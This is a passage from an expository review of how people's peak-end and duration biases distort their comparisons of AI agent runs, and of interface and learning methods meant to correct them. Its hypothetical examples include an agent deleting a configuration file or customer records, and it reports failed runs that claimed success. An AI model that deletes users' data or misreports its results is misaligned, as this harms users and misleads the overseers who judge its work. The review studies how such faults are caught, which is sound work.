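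The charts didn't remove the influence of peaks and endings, though. The peak-end rule best described 34% of the students who saw full charts in the first experiment and 38% in the second, compared with 19% of those who read the original lists. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the charts made students less likely to follow the rule.

An interface for comparing agent runs could draw both runs on one axis, long enough for the longer run. The height of the bars can't show the value of each step, because nobody has measured it, and if someone had, a program could add up the values without a judge. But software can record some of the resources each step uses, such as time, money and the user's attention, measured by messages sent. Bars showing these would make forty small wasted searches visible as an area. The chart would need a clear label saying that it shows resources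 used, since a plain chart of activity could make the longer run look more diligent.

Telling reviewers how many steps a task usually takes may also help. *Duration sensitivity depends on stimulus familiarity* (2009) proposes that people ignore the duration of an isolated event because they have nothing to compare it with, and that they can judge the duration when the event is familiar. A reviewer who has never fixed a date bug may not know whether 45 steps is a lot. The other run gives her one comparison, and the usual number of steps for similar bugs would give her another.

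### Marking the moments worth checking

An interface can point judges to important details they might miss in a long recording. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) built one for comparing two videos of a robot arm that picks up a can and places it in a bin. Buttons jump to keyframes: every collision, the can's highest point, its closest approach to the edge of the table, the pick-up and the release. The interface also charts each video's most unusual feature, such as its total time or the robot's power use.

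Forty-two people took part, half using this interface and half a plain one. Each compared 105 pairs, ten of which came up a second time. People with the new interface repeated their earlier choice 89% of the time, compared with 79% for the others. They took about 31 minutes instead of 23, but didn't find the work more mentally demanding. The new interface also chose the order of the pairs and gave people feedback on their consistency, so the keyframes may not be the only reason for the improvement.

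Judges can be consistent and still be wrong, for example if they always reject the robot that bumps into something, even when the collision did no harm. The keyframes are also close to a list of peaks and endings. According to the snapshot explanation of the peak-end rule, people judge an episode by the few pictures they remember, and this interface supplies such pictures. All 21 people with the plain interface had noticed collisions, so marking them mainly drew more attention to them. One participant asked for a measure of how severe each collision was, because some harmed neither the can nor the robot.

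The charts could have the opposite effect. With the plain interface, 18 of the 21 people overlooked power use and six overlooked time. Both are totals over the whole video, so a judge who relies on a few moments would miss them. However, the interface with charts showed such a total only when it was unusually high or low. Lyu and colleagues didn't measure how much weight judges gave to each moment, so it's unclear whether keyframes strengthen peaks. Every clip also lasted at most eight seconds and ended in success, so judges had little to forget.

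A tool that automatically highlights an agent's log would probably mark error messages, deleted files and the final report. This could help a reviewer notice that agent B deleted the configuration file, but it could also lead her to skip the wasted search. It may be safer to mark every step that changed the user's files or accounts, and to show beside each whether the change remained at the end. The reviewer would then see agent B's deletion together with its repair.

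To test whether highlighting strengthens the peak effect, developers could highlight a harmless error message for half of the judges. If those judges penalize the run more than the others do, the highlighting has distorted their judgment. Asking people to label only the highlighted moments would save time, but the data would leave out the rest of the run.

### Cutting the run into parts

Dividing an experience into parts makes its overall shape matter less to how people rate it. Ariely and Zauberman (2000), in *On the Making of an Experience*, had 54 students listen to sequences of annoying sounds and rate each sequence from 0 to 100. All the sequences contained the same total amount of noise, but some grew louder toward the end and others grew quieter. In half of the trials, five-second silences divided the sequence into five parts.

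Without the silences, students gave an average rating of 81 to sequences that grew louder at the end and 51 to those that grew quieter. With the silences, the averages were 74 and 59. The gap fell from 30 points to about 15, although students still gave only one rating per sequence. In a second experiment, 120 students watched an investment portfolio change in value, either smoothly or in five distinct jumps. The pattern again had less effect when the value changed in jumps.

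Ariely and Zauberman suggest that once a part of an experience is over, people remember an overall impression of it but forget how it changed from moment to moment. They then roughly average these impressions, so the final moment affects only one of them. The average doesn't depend on the number of parts. Dividing a log into parts should therefore weaken the effect of a good ending, but not people's tendency to neglect length.

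If judges score each part of a run separately, a program can add up the scores. The shared-folder example shows that this works only if the runs are split in the right places. Run A's steps do harm of 2, 5 and 8, and run B adds a tidying step that does harm of 4. Suppose a judge scores each part by the mean of its peak and its end. The table shows how often the combined scores would favor run B, the worse run. In the two middle rows, run A is split into (2, 5) and (8).

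| Parts of run B | The judge averages the parts | A program adds the parts |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 5, 8, 4), with run A also uncut | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (2, 5) (8, 4) | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| (2, 5) (8) (4) | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Every step separate in both runs | 0.56 | 0.02 |

When the deletion and the tidying fall in the same part of the log, the milder tidying makes the whole part look less harmful, and adding up the parts' scores doesn't correct this. When the tidying has its own part, the program adds its harm to the total. Cutting a log every ten steps could therefore preserve the error, while cutting it wherever the agent turns to a new aim would avoid it in this example.

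### Labeling steps and subgoals

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides runs by subgoal. It covers 305 tasks for agents that operate a computer, with about nine subgoals per task. A language model proposed the subgoals and people corrected them. For every step, an annotator recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was achievable, whether the step made progress toward it and whether it was completed in that step. A reviewer labeled the same run independently before giving the annotator feedback.

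The two people agreed almost perfectly about which subgoal a step served (a kappa of 0.99) and whether it completed the subgoal (0.94). They agreed slightly less about progress (0.87) and achievability (0.85). When people chose between whole runs in Plan-RewardBench, kappa was between 0.71 and 0.86. The tasks and annotators also differed, so the method may not explain the whole gap. The annotators for OSWorld-Pro had at least six months of experience with similar work and had passed several tests.

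Labels like these make wasted steps hard to overlook. Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal but took more than 50 steps that served none of them. Someone who compared only the final results would see nothing wrong.

Producing the labels took annotators between 5 and 20 hours per task, and the whole project took more than 5,000 hours. AI judges could do some of the work. On a measure where 100 is a perfect match with the human labels, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 for recognizing completed subgoals, and a second person scored 98. For recognizing progress, the model scored 75 and the person 94. People would therefore still have to judge what the steps between completed subgoals contributed, and a judge who follows the peak-end rule tends to ignore those steps.

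A list of subgoals can also hide harm. The agent in the shared folder could complete the subgoal "rename the files" and delete the customer records along the way. If the list doesn't include leaving everything else intact, the run still gets full marks. The labels also don't show how much each subgoal is worth to the user.

*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler label that does include setbacks. Annotators watched recordings of a robot folding towels and marked each short interval as progress, regress or no change. Five annotators each labeled 250 samples this way in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when they had to mark exactly where each stage of the task began and ended.

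A robot trained with a reward model based on these labels succeeded in 92.3% of attempts, compared with 78.5% for one trained with an earlier reward model based on stages. A change to the training method then raised the rate to 99.4%. The two reward models also differed in design, so it isn't certain that the labels caused the first improvement.

Three-way labels would correct the distortion in both earlier examples. If each harmful step counts as −1, run A scores −3 and run B scores −4. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives run B a 27% chance of winning, down from 88% with a peak-end judge. If each useful step counts as +1, run C scores 6 and run D scores 3, so run D's chance of winning falls from 92% to 5%.

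However, the labels don't show how much a step helps or harms. Deleting customer records counts the same as misnaming one file, and two trivial useful steps would outweigh the deletion. An extra label for serious, lasting harm would prevent this. An agent could also raise its score by splitting one useful action into several. Mao and colleagues limit that problem by treating every completed attempt as the same total progress.

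### Scoring success and quality separately

A single verdict mixes whether the agent succeeded with how well it worked. The annotators for *OSReward* judged these one after the other. Three people independently decided whether each of 1,019 runs had succeeded, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements together. Annotators then rated the 440 successful runs 0, 0.5 or 1 for efficiency (how free the run was of wasted steps) and for alignment (how well the actions matched the user's intent). For the failed runs, they recorded which kinds of error had caused the failure.

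The annotators failed any run in which the agent had not obtained or checked the answer through the computer, even if the answer was correct. This rule makes it harder to excuse a poor process because the run ended well. The labeling took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per run, counting the work of all annotators and reviewers.

In the date-bug example, both agents would pass the first question. The reviewer would then have to consider agent B's wasted search when rating efficiency, and its deletion of the configuration file when rating alignment. The reviewer wouldn't rate agent B's clear closing summary separately, but a good impression of it could still raise both ratings, as an overall impression may have done with the clinic patients' ratings.

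If raters judge quality only after success, a run that fails harmlessly and one that fails after deleting customer records both get no quality rating. The recorded errors could distinguish the two, but only if developers use those errors in training.

AI judges are not yet good at these ratings. The best ones were right about success almost 90% of the time on the full collection. But on quality, GPT-5.5, the best model overall, scored 68% for efficiency and 59% for alignment, averaged over the possible ratings. Only two alignment ratings occur in the data, so a judge that always chose the same one would score 50%. Most AI judges gave nearly every run the top alignment rating.

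In *OSReward*, hiding the agent's own account made AI judges less accurate, even though they often accepted failed runs that claimed success. Hiding all the agent's thoughts and actions, while leaving the last screenshots visible, lowered their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average. Hiding only the thoughts lowered it by 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of the verdicts. Withholding only the closing message until judges have inspected the result might limit the influence of confident claims, but this experiment didn't test that.

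### Changing the question or training the judge

Developers can also try to make people choose the way the algorithm assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with the delivery-van game. They tried to get participants to judge a path by either its summed reward or its regret.

In the first experiment, one group saw each path's total reward on the screen, another saw its total regret, and a third saw neither. Each group had about 40 people. The first two groups weren't told to use the number they saw, but their choices fit it significantly better than the third group's did (p < 0.01 in both cases). This shows that people can choose by reward or regret when a program has calculated the totals. But a developer who wants to learn what the steps are worth can't display the totals, because she doesn't know them yet.

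In the second experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and let them practice with feedback. With ten people per group, both kinds of training made choices fit the intended rule better (again p < 0.01). Learning algorithms that assumed regret then produced near-optimal drivers more often from the trained group's choices than from the untrained group's. When people were trained on summed reward, the algorithms for that rule did comparatively poorly, even though people's choices fit the rule better. The researchers attribute this to choices that left too much about the underlying rewards undetermined.

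The researchers then taught people the rules in the van game and tested them in a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in summed reward carried over, but training in regret did not. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule, so fatigue may have been the reason. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people already chose largely by regret. Untrained people's choices matched the regret rule more closely than the choices of people trained in summed reward matched the summed-reward rule.

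A third experiment changed only the question, with nine people per group. Compared with the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly toward summed reward (p < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly change how well choices fit regret. In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the van to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to both the rewards so far and the van's new position. It did so only slightly, and instead moved choices significantly toward regret.

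The statistical tests in the training and question experiments compared individual choices, and the groups were small, so a few unusual people could have influenced the results. The two paths in each pair also had the same length and starting point. The experiments therefore show that interfaces and training can change how people combine values, but they don't show whether either can make people account for a run's length or give its ending less weight.

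A question that works in the game could backfire with agent runs, where the phrase "immediate outcomes" might direct attention to the last few steps. Asking about decision-making may not prevent outcome bias, since a similar instruction didn't prevent it in Baron and Hershey's study. Asking which agent did better work, instead of which felt better to work with, may make the ending count for less, as Zauberman and colleagues' results suggest. Changing the wording takes almost no effort, but developers should expect small effects and test each version.

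Training for agent runs could teach a routine instead of a calculation. Judges might list any lasting damage, check what the agent repaired, look for wasted work and only then choose. Practice pairs could include runs C and D, with feedback on why C is better. But judges could start to reproduce their instructor's priorities. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people use their values without changing the values. That distinction is clear in a game with fixed scores for sheep and coins, but it is much harder to maintain when an instructor explains how serious a deleted file is.

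### Judging during the run or after its consequences

Rating an experience while it happens also reduces the effect of its pattern on the final rating. In the sound experiment, half the students continuously moved a marker to show how annoyed they felt, then rated the whole sequence. The gap in final ratings between sequences that ended louder and those that ended quieter was 27.6 points among students who gave only the final rating, and 18.5 among those who also used the marker. Ariely and Zauberman think that continuous rating leads people to divide the sequence into parts themselves.

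Frequent ratings may bring an overall score closer to the average, but they aren't enough to prevent the wrong choice. Students in the cold-water experiment rated their discomfort throughout, and most still chose the longer trial, even though it contained more pain.

An annotator who rates each step as she reads also can't know what that step will lead to. In the travel-planning run, she might approve the step where the agent misread the price and then blame the step where the numbers stopped making sense. She should therefore be able to change her earlier ratings once she has seen the rest of the run, although this takes longer.

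Asking users to judge a run after its consequences are known addresses a different error. A user who receives a confident report may not discover until the next day that the program still misreads dates. Her first verdict depends partly on the report, but a later one can reflect whether the program works. The mistakes of Park and Choi's AI judge showed that careful reading can't always replace seeing what happens.

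Delaying the judgment makes outcome bias more likely, however, because the judge may blame an agent for bad luck such as a failed download. Before revealing the consequences, developers could ask the judge which agent decided better, and afterward ask which run turned out better. They could also repeat the uncertain step several times and show how often it works, so that the judge sees the usual result instead of a single lucky or unlucky one.

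A later judgment can include only the consequences that have appeared by then. A badly written summary annoys the user at once, but a missing customer record may go unnoticed for months, so someone would still need to check for lasting changes. The judge should also keep access to the log, because without it she may remember only that something went wrong.

### Matching the design to the error

No experiment appears to have shown that any of these designs reduces how much peaks and endings affect people's judgments of agent runs. The table lists the most promising design for each error, the kind of evidence for it and the main way it could backfire.

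| Error in the judgment | Design to try | Tested on agent runs? | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring length and small costs | A chart of costs with the same axis for both runs | No, only on discomfort ratings | Length looks like effort |
| Giving the ending too much weight | Separate parts that follow the agent's aims | No, only on sounds and portfolios | The verdict follows the average, not the total |
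| Overreacting to a harmless but striking step | Marked steps shown with their lasting effects | No, and a test of keyframes on robot videos didn't measure this error | The marks make the step more striking |
| Forgiving serious harm after a milder ending | Progress and regress labels | No, only on towel folding, without a test for this error | The labels ignore the size of the harm |
| Overlooking waste in a successful run | Step labels or a separate efficiency rating | Yes, but without a comparison with overall verdicts | Harm outside the categories goes unrecorded |
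| Blaming an agent for bad luck | A question about the decision before the result appears | No, and related wording had weak effects in a game | Judges miss consequences they should count |
| Believing the final report | A check of the result before reading the report | No | Judges lack context they need |

Developers can test which error is most common among their judges. Liersch and McKenzie describe a pair of episodes, one with discomfort of 2, 5 and 8, and another that continues with a 6. The longer episode has a higher average (5.25 against 5), so judges who average or add should consider it worse. The mean of its peak and end is lower (7 against 8), so judges who follow the peak-end rule should consider it milder. Testing judges on agent runs with the same pattern of harm would show whether a project needs to worry about endings or mainly about length.

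The time each design takes also determines how widely developers can use it. The 5,000 hours spent on OSWorld-Pro would be enough for more than 300,000 quick comparisons at 57 seconds each, but these wouldn't remove a bias that the judges share. It might be better to use the same hours to collect quick votes on most pairs and step-by-step labels on a random sample. Where the votes and labels disagree, developers could see which steps the quick judges had missed.

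## Can the learner correct for the distortion?

Developers can also leave people's judgments as they are and give the learning algorithm a more realistic model of how people make them. If a judge counts the last step three times as heavily as the others, an algorithm that accounts for this can divide that step's apparent value by three. Several existing methods let steps count unequally. They were developed mainly to train better robots from few comparisons, but they could in principle correct a bias if someone can tell which part of the unequal weighting is bias.

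### Learning how much each step counts

*Preference Transformer* is the best-known method of this kind. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, argued that people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments, so a learner shouldn't assume that every step counts equally. They scored a segment as a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + w_H × r_H

Here H is the number of steps. The reward r for a step can depend on everything up to that step, and the weight w can depend on the whole segment, including later steps. The difference between two segments' scores goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current situation and action, this is the usual additive model.

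The learner has to estimate the weights itself. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, calculates how relevant each step is to every other step and expresses this as shares that add up to one. A step's weight is the average share it receives. Training adjusts the rewards and weights together to make people's choices as probable as possible.

Kim and colleagues labeled 100 to 1,000 pairs of segments per task themselves, then trained simulated robots on rewards learned from those labels. The table compares their method with the additive model, with an earlier network that uses the history but weights all steps equally, and with the benchmark's own reward. The first two rows are scores relative to an expert, and the third is a success rate in percent.

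| Tasks | Additive | History, equal weights | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Walking and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Handling objects | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gains in the first two rows are large, but they don't show that the weights captured a bias. The method also did well with simulated judges who simply added up the rewards, so some of the gain probably comes from the network itself.

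The weights always add up to one, so the score is a weighted average and can reproduce the peak-end rule exactly. For run B from the shared-folder example, with harms of 2, 5, 8 and 4, the learner could put half the weight on the deletion (8) and half on the tidying (4). The score also doesn't reflect length, because twelve steps worth 3 each have the same average as six. This made no difference in the experiments, where all segments had the same length, but whole agent runs vary in length.

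Kim and colleagues use the weights only to explain people's choices and train the robot on the rewards alone, which could in principle remove a peak-end bias. If the learner found the true rewards, run A would total −15 and run B −19, so the agent would learn not to tidy. But adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the differences between the weighted averages, so the learner can't tell from people's choices which set of rewards is right. With the higher rewards, run A would total 0 and run B +1, and the agent would learn to tidy. A learner that mistakes regret for reward has the same trouble working out which reward is zero.

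### Rewards that depend on a running state

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, kept the sum but let each reward depend on a hidden state that builds up over the run:

score = sum over steps of reward(situation, action, hidden state)

new hidden state = update(old hidden state, situation, action)

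The hidden state could store the worst moment so far, or the judge's mood. The leaky integrator that explained people's choices between sequences of coins is one example of such a model, with its running value as the hidden state. A neural network learns both the hidden state's update and the reward.

Early and colleagues tested the idea with simulated judges. In one task, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already picked up a key, but the learner sees only the agent's position and the total score for each run. The additive learner predicted that score with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the hidden-state model that did best overall. The judges gave exact scores, which contain much more information than choices between two runs, so the result shows only that such a model can work under favorable conditions.

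Whether the agent has the key is a fact about the world, and the agent should take it into account. But a judge's memory of the worst moment might be a bias that the agent should ignore. Early and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same in both cases. Their example is a holiday planner that learns from customers' star ratings and spends more of the budget on important moments because the ratings follow the peak-end rule. They leave open whether an agent should maximize the reward with this bias included or removed.

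### Weights from an expert

A developer can also take the weights from somewhere other than the judge's choices. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) give more weight to steps that resemble something an expert did. For each step, their method finds the most similar step in an expert demonstration and measures the distance d between the two. The weight is

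w = exp(−d/τ) / (sum of exp(−d/τ) over all steps in the segment)

The constant τ controls how unequal the weights are. With τ = 1, three steps at distances of 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A very large τ makes the weights nearly equal.

With 200 human labels and one demonstration, robots trained this way succeeded in 56% of attempts at closing a box and 70% of attempts at sweeping an object into a hole. Robots trained with Preference Transformer, which had no demonstration, succeeded in 19% and 39%. This test didn't include the additive model. In a larger comparison on eight tasks with 100 labels each, Preference Transformer did worse than the additive model on seven, so learning the weights from choices alone can hurt performance when data are scarce. Gao and colleagues' method beat the additive model on all eight.

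These weights reflect what good work looks like, not what a judge remembers. If judges give the ending too much weight and the method doesn't, the learner will fit their choices by overvaluing whatever agents do at the end. The method also gives little weight to serious mistakes, because good demonstrations contain none. To match people's dislike of a run in which the agent deleted customer records, the learner must then give the deletion a very large penalty, which may take many comparisons to learn.

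### When people step in

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested an idea inspired by the peak-end rule, using 876 corrections that 120 people made after stopping a robot arm mid-movement. One account is that a person's opinion of the robot falls steadily until she steps in. The other, called "peak and drop", is that her opinion first rises to a high point and then falls.

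For each account, Wang and Fitzgerald trained a neural network to assign values to the moments before a correction, so that the values followed the pattern the account predicted. In the peak-and-drop version, the algorithm alternated between estimating when the peak occurred and refitting the values. The researchers then used the values to infer where the person wanted the arm to go and to predict how soon she would correct it.

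| Test (lower is better) | Steady decline | Peak and drop |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between inferred and actual goal | 0.159 | 0.239 |
| Average error in forecasting the correction | 0.94 seconds | 1.11 seconds |

Steady decline did better on both tests, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly on the first. Shuffling the values made the forecasts worse under both accounts, so the order carried information that the values alone did not.

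This is weak evidence against the peak-end rule, because the rule concerns how people judge an episode afterwards, and Wang and Fitzgerald modeled how people's opinions change while the robot is still moving. They also used only recordings that ended in a correction, which may favor an account in which things get steadily worse, and the peak-and-drop version had an extra unknown to estimate. Still, the result suggests developers should test a peak against a simpler pattern before building it into a model of people's judgments.

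Corrections may be more useful for learning about individual moments. Comparing the corrected movement with the robot's planned movement, moment by moment, reduced the mismatch in the inferred goal to 0.073. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to train a robot, so it isn't known whether doing so would improve its behavior.

### Why choices can't identify the bias

A learner that predicts a judge's choices perfectly has also learned her mistakes. To correct them, it must separate what she values from how she combines those values into a verdict.

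Suppose every run has five steps and ends with a summary for the user. A judge's choices fit a model in which each of the first four steps adds 1 to the score and the summary adds 6. There are at least two explanations:

| Explanation | Value of the summary | Weight of the last step | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary is a valued outcome | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| The last step has an end effect | 2 | 3 | 6 |

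Both explanations predict the same choices, so no number of additional comparisons of runs that end with a summary would show which is correct. But the agent's best action depends on which is correct. If it has time for either the summary or three more checks worth 1 each, it should write the summary under the first explanation and do the checks under the second.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version of this. Suppose a learner is given exactly what a person would do in every situation and has to infer her reward function. Her "planner" is the procedure that turns what she wants into what she does, including all her biases. Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce that behavior anyway. For a judge comparing runs, the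 planner corresponds to the rule she uses to reach a verdict.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior is not a reliable way to find the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. By this measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. The sensible explanation is hardly shorter than one in which she wants the exact opposite and always picks what she likes least.

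They illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, whose decision to call with a strong hand could serve opposite goals. She may want to win money and think her cards are probably better than Bob's. Or she may want Bob to win, because she likes him, and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone isn't enough, and that a learner also needs *normative assumptions* about what people value or what counts as a mistake. Developers can easily rule out the absurd cases by assuming that judges usually prefer what they value more. But that assumption doesn't help with the summary, since both explanations in the table describe a fairly sensible person.

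### Measuring the steps separately

The most direct way to separate values from weights is to have the same judges rate single steps. A judge who rates the summary six times as valuable as an ordinary step probably values it as an outcome, but if she rates it only twice as valuable, the rest of its influence probably comes from its position.

Some of the psychology experiments worked this way. In the cold-water experiment, the dial readings showed that the extra 30 seconds hurt, so the students couldn't have preferred the longer trial because they enjoyed its ending. The auction in the coin experiment served the same purpose.

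Developers could ask judges to choose between single steps from agent runs. A one-step run gets the same score whether a judge adds the steps, averages them or follows the peak-end rule, so these choices show how much the steps differ in value whichever rule the judge uses. Comparing a step with doing nothing, which has a value of zero, then shows where zero falls on the scale.

Runs A and B show what this information is worth. A peak-end judge chooses run B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 2 between the scores. A learner that knows her rule can solve for the harm done by tidying:

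8 − (8 + harm of tidying) / 2 = 2, so harm of tidying = 4

This answer is correct, and it comes from the same choices that led an additive learner to value tidying at +2. But the calculation relies on knowing that the deletion did 8 units of harm. Without that figure, the learner would know only that tidying is 4 units less harmful than the deletion. If the deletion had done only 3 units of harm, tidying would have a benefit of 1.

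To rate a step, judges would need to know its lasting effects, which a single line of a log rarely shows. Because step ratings are slow to collect, developers might get them for a small sample of runs and use them to estimate the weights for the rest. Using the ratings as the standard also makes a normative assumption that a person's view of a step on its own is closer to what she values than her view of the whole run.

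### Moving a step

Changing the order of the steps tests for an end effect more directly. Suppose the agent writes the summary second instead of last, with the same content and final result. If the summary is worth 6 wherever it comes, both versions score 10 and judges should split evenly. If it is worth 2 and the last step counts three times, the original scores 10 and the reordered version scores 8, so judges should choose the original 88% of the time.

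This requires steps that can be swapped without changing the result. An agent can't test a fix before writing it, and a summary written too early would be incomplete. Independent parts of a task are better suited, such as renaming two unrelated files or answering two separate questions. Developers could also reorder the steps in the log of a finished run, as long as the new order remains believable.

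Users sometimes have good reasons to care about order, such as needing one answer urgently and so wanting the agent to find it first. Developers should therefore choose tasks in which timing has no consequences or tell judges that the user sees the results only at the end. Reordering also doesn't show how much weight judges give the peak, because both versions contain the same peak. To measure that, developers would need separate values for the steps.

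### When a known bias helps

A biased judge's choices can be more informative than an unbiased judge's if the learner accounts for the bias. Suppose two runs contain the same two steps in opposite order. A judge who adds up the values of the steps has no preference between the runs, so her choice doesn't reveal which step she values more. A judge who counts the last step double will tend to prefer the run that ends with the step she values more, so a learner that accounts for the double weight can infer which step that is.

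In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found a similar effect in simulations of learning from people's behavior. They modeled eight departures from perfect rationality, including one based on duration neglect, in which a person cares about the highest single reward instead of the sum. With the longest demonstrations and the best setting for each bias, the learner inferred the reward more accurately from seven of the eight than from perfectly rational behavior.

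In a driving example, drivers who plan far ahead merge into the same gap whether or not they care much about speed, so their behavior reveals almost nothing about their preferences. Shortsighted drivers reveal more, because they try to overtake if they care a lot about speed and merge if they don't. With four possible sets of preferences, the behavior of the most shortsighted drivers supplied about half the information needed to identify the right one.

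The benefit depends on knowing the bias. Chan and colleagues found that when the learner assumed people were rational apart from random errors, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. They also found that assuming the right type of bias, with only a rough idea of its strength, was often much better than assuming random errors. Hong and colleagues similarly found that the inferred reward improves as the learner's model of people becomes more accurate.

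Correcting for a bias that a judge doesn't have is also a mistake. The next table shows the harm that a learner would infer for the tidying step in run B, given the true harm of the other steps. The true figure for tidying is 4, and a negative figure means that the learner would count tidying as a benefit.

| How the judge really decides | Inferred harm if the learner assumes adding | Inferred harm if the learner assumes the peak-end rule |
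|---|---|---|
| Adds up the steps | 4 | 12 |
| Averages the steps | −0.25 | 7.5 |
| Follows the peak-end rule | −2 | 4 |

The peak-end rule is the safer assumption in this example, because it always leads the learner to identify the tidying as harmful. But if judges actually add or average, the learner overestimates the harm, and an agent trained on those inflated penalties might avoid useful steps that carry a small risk.

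Chan and colleagues gave each simulated person a single known bias, but real judges differ from one another, as Liersch and McKenzie's students did. Developers would therefore need enough single-step choices and reordered pairs from each judge to estimate that judge's weights, or at least to sort judges into groups. They can't collect enough for either purpose in an arena where most people vote only once or twice.
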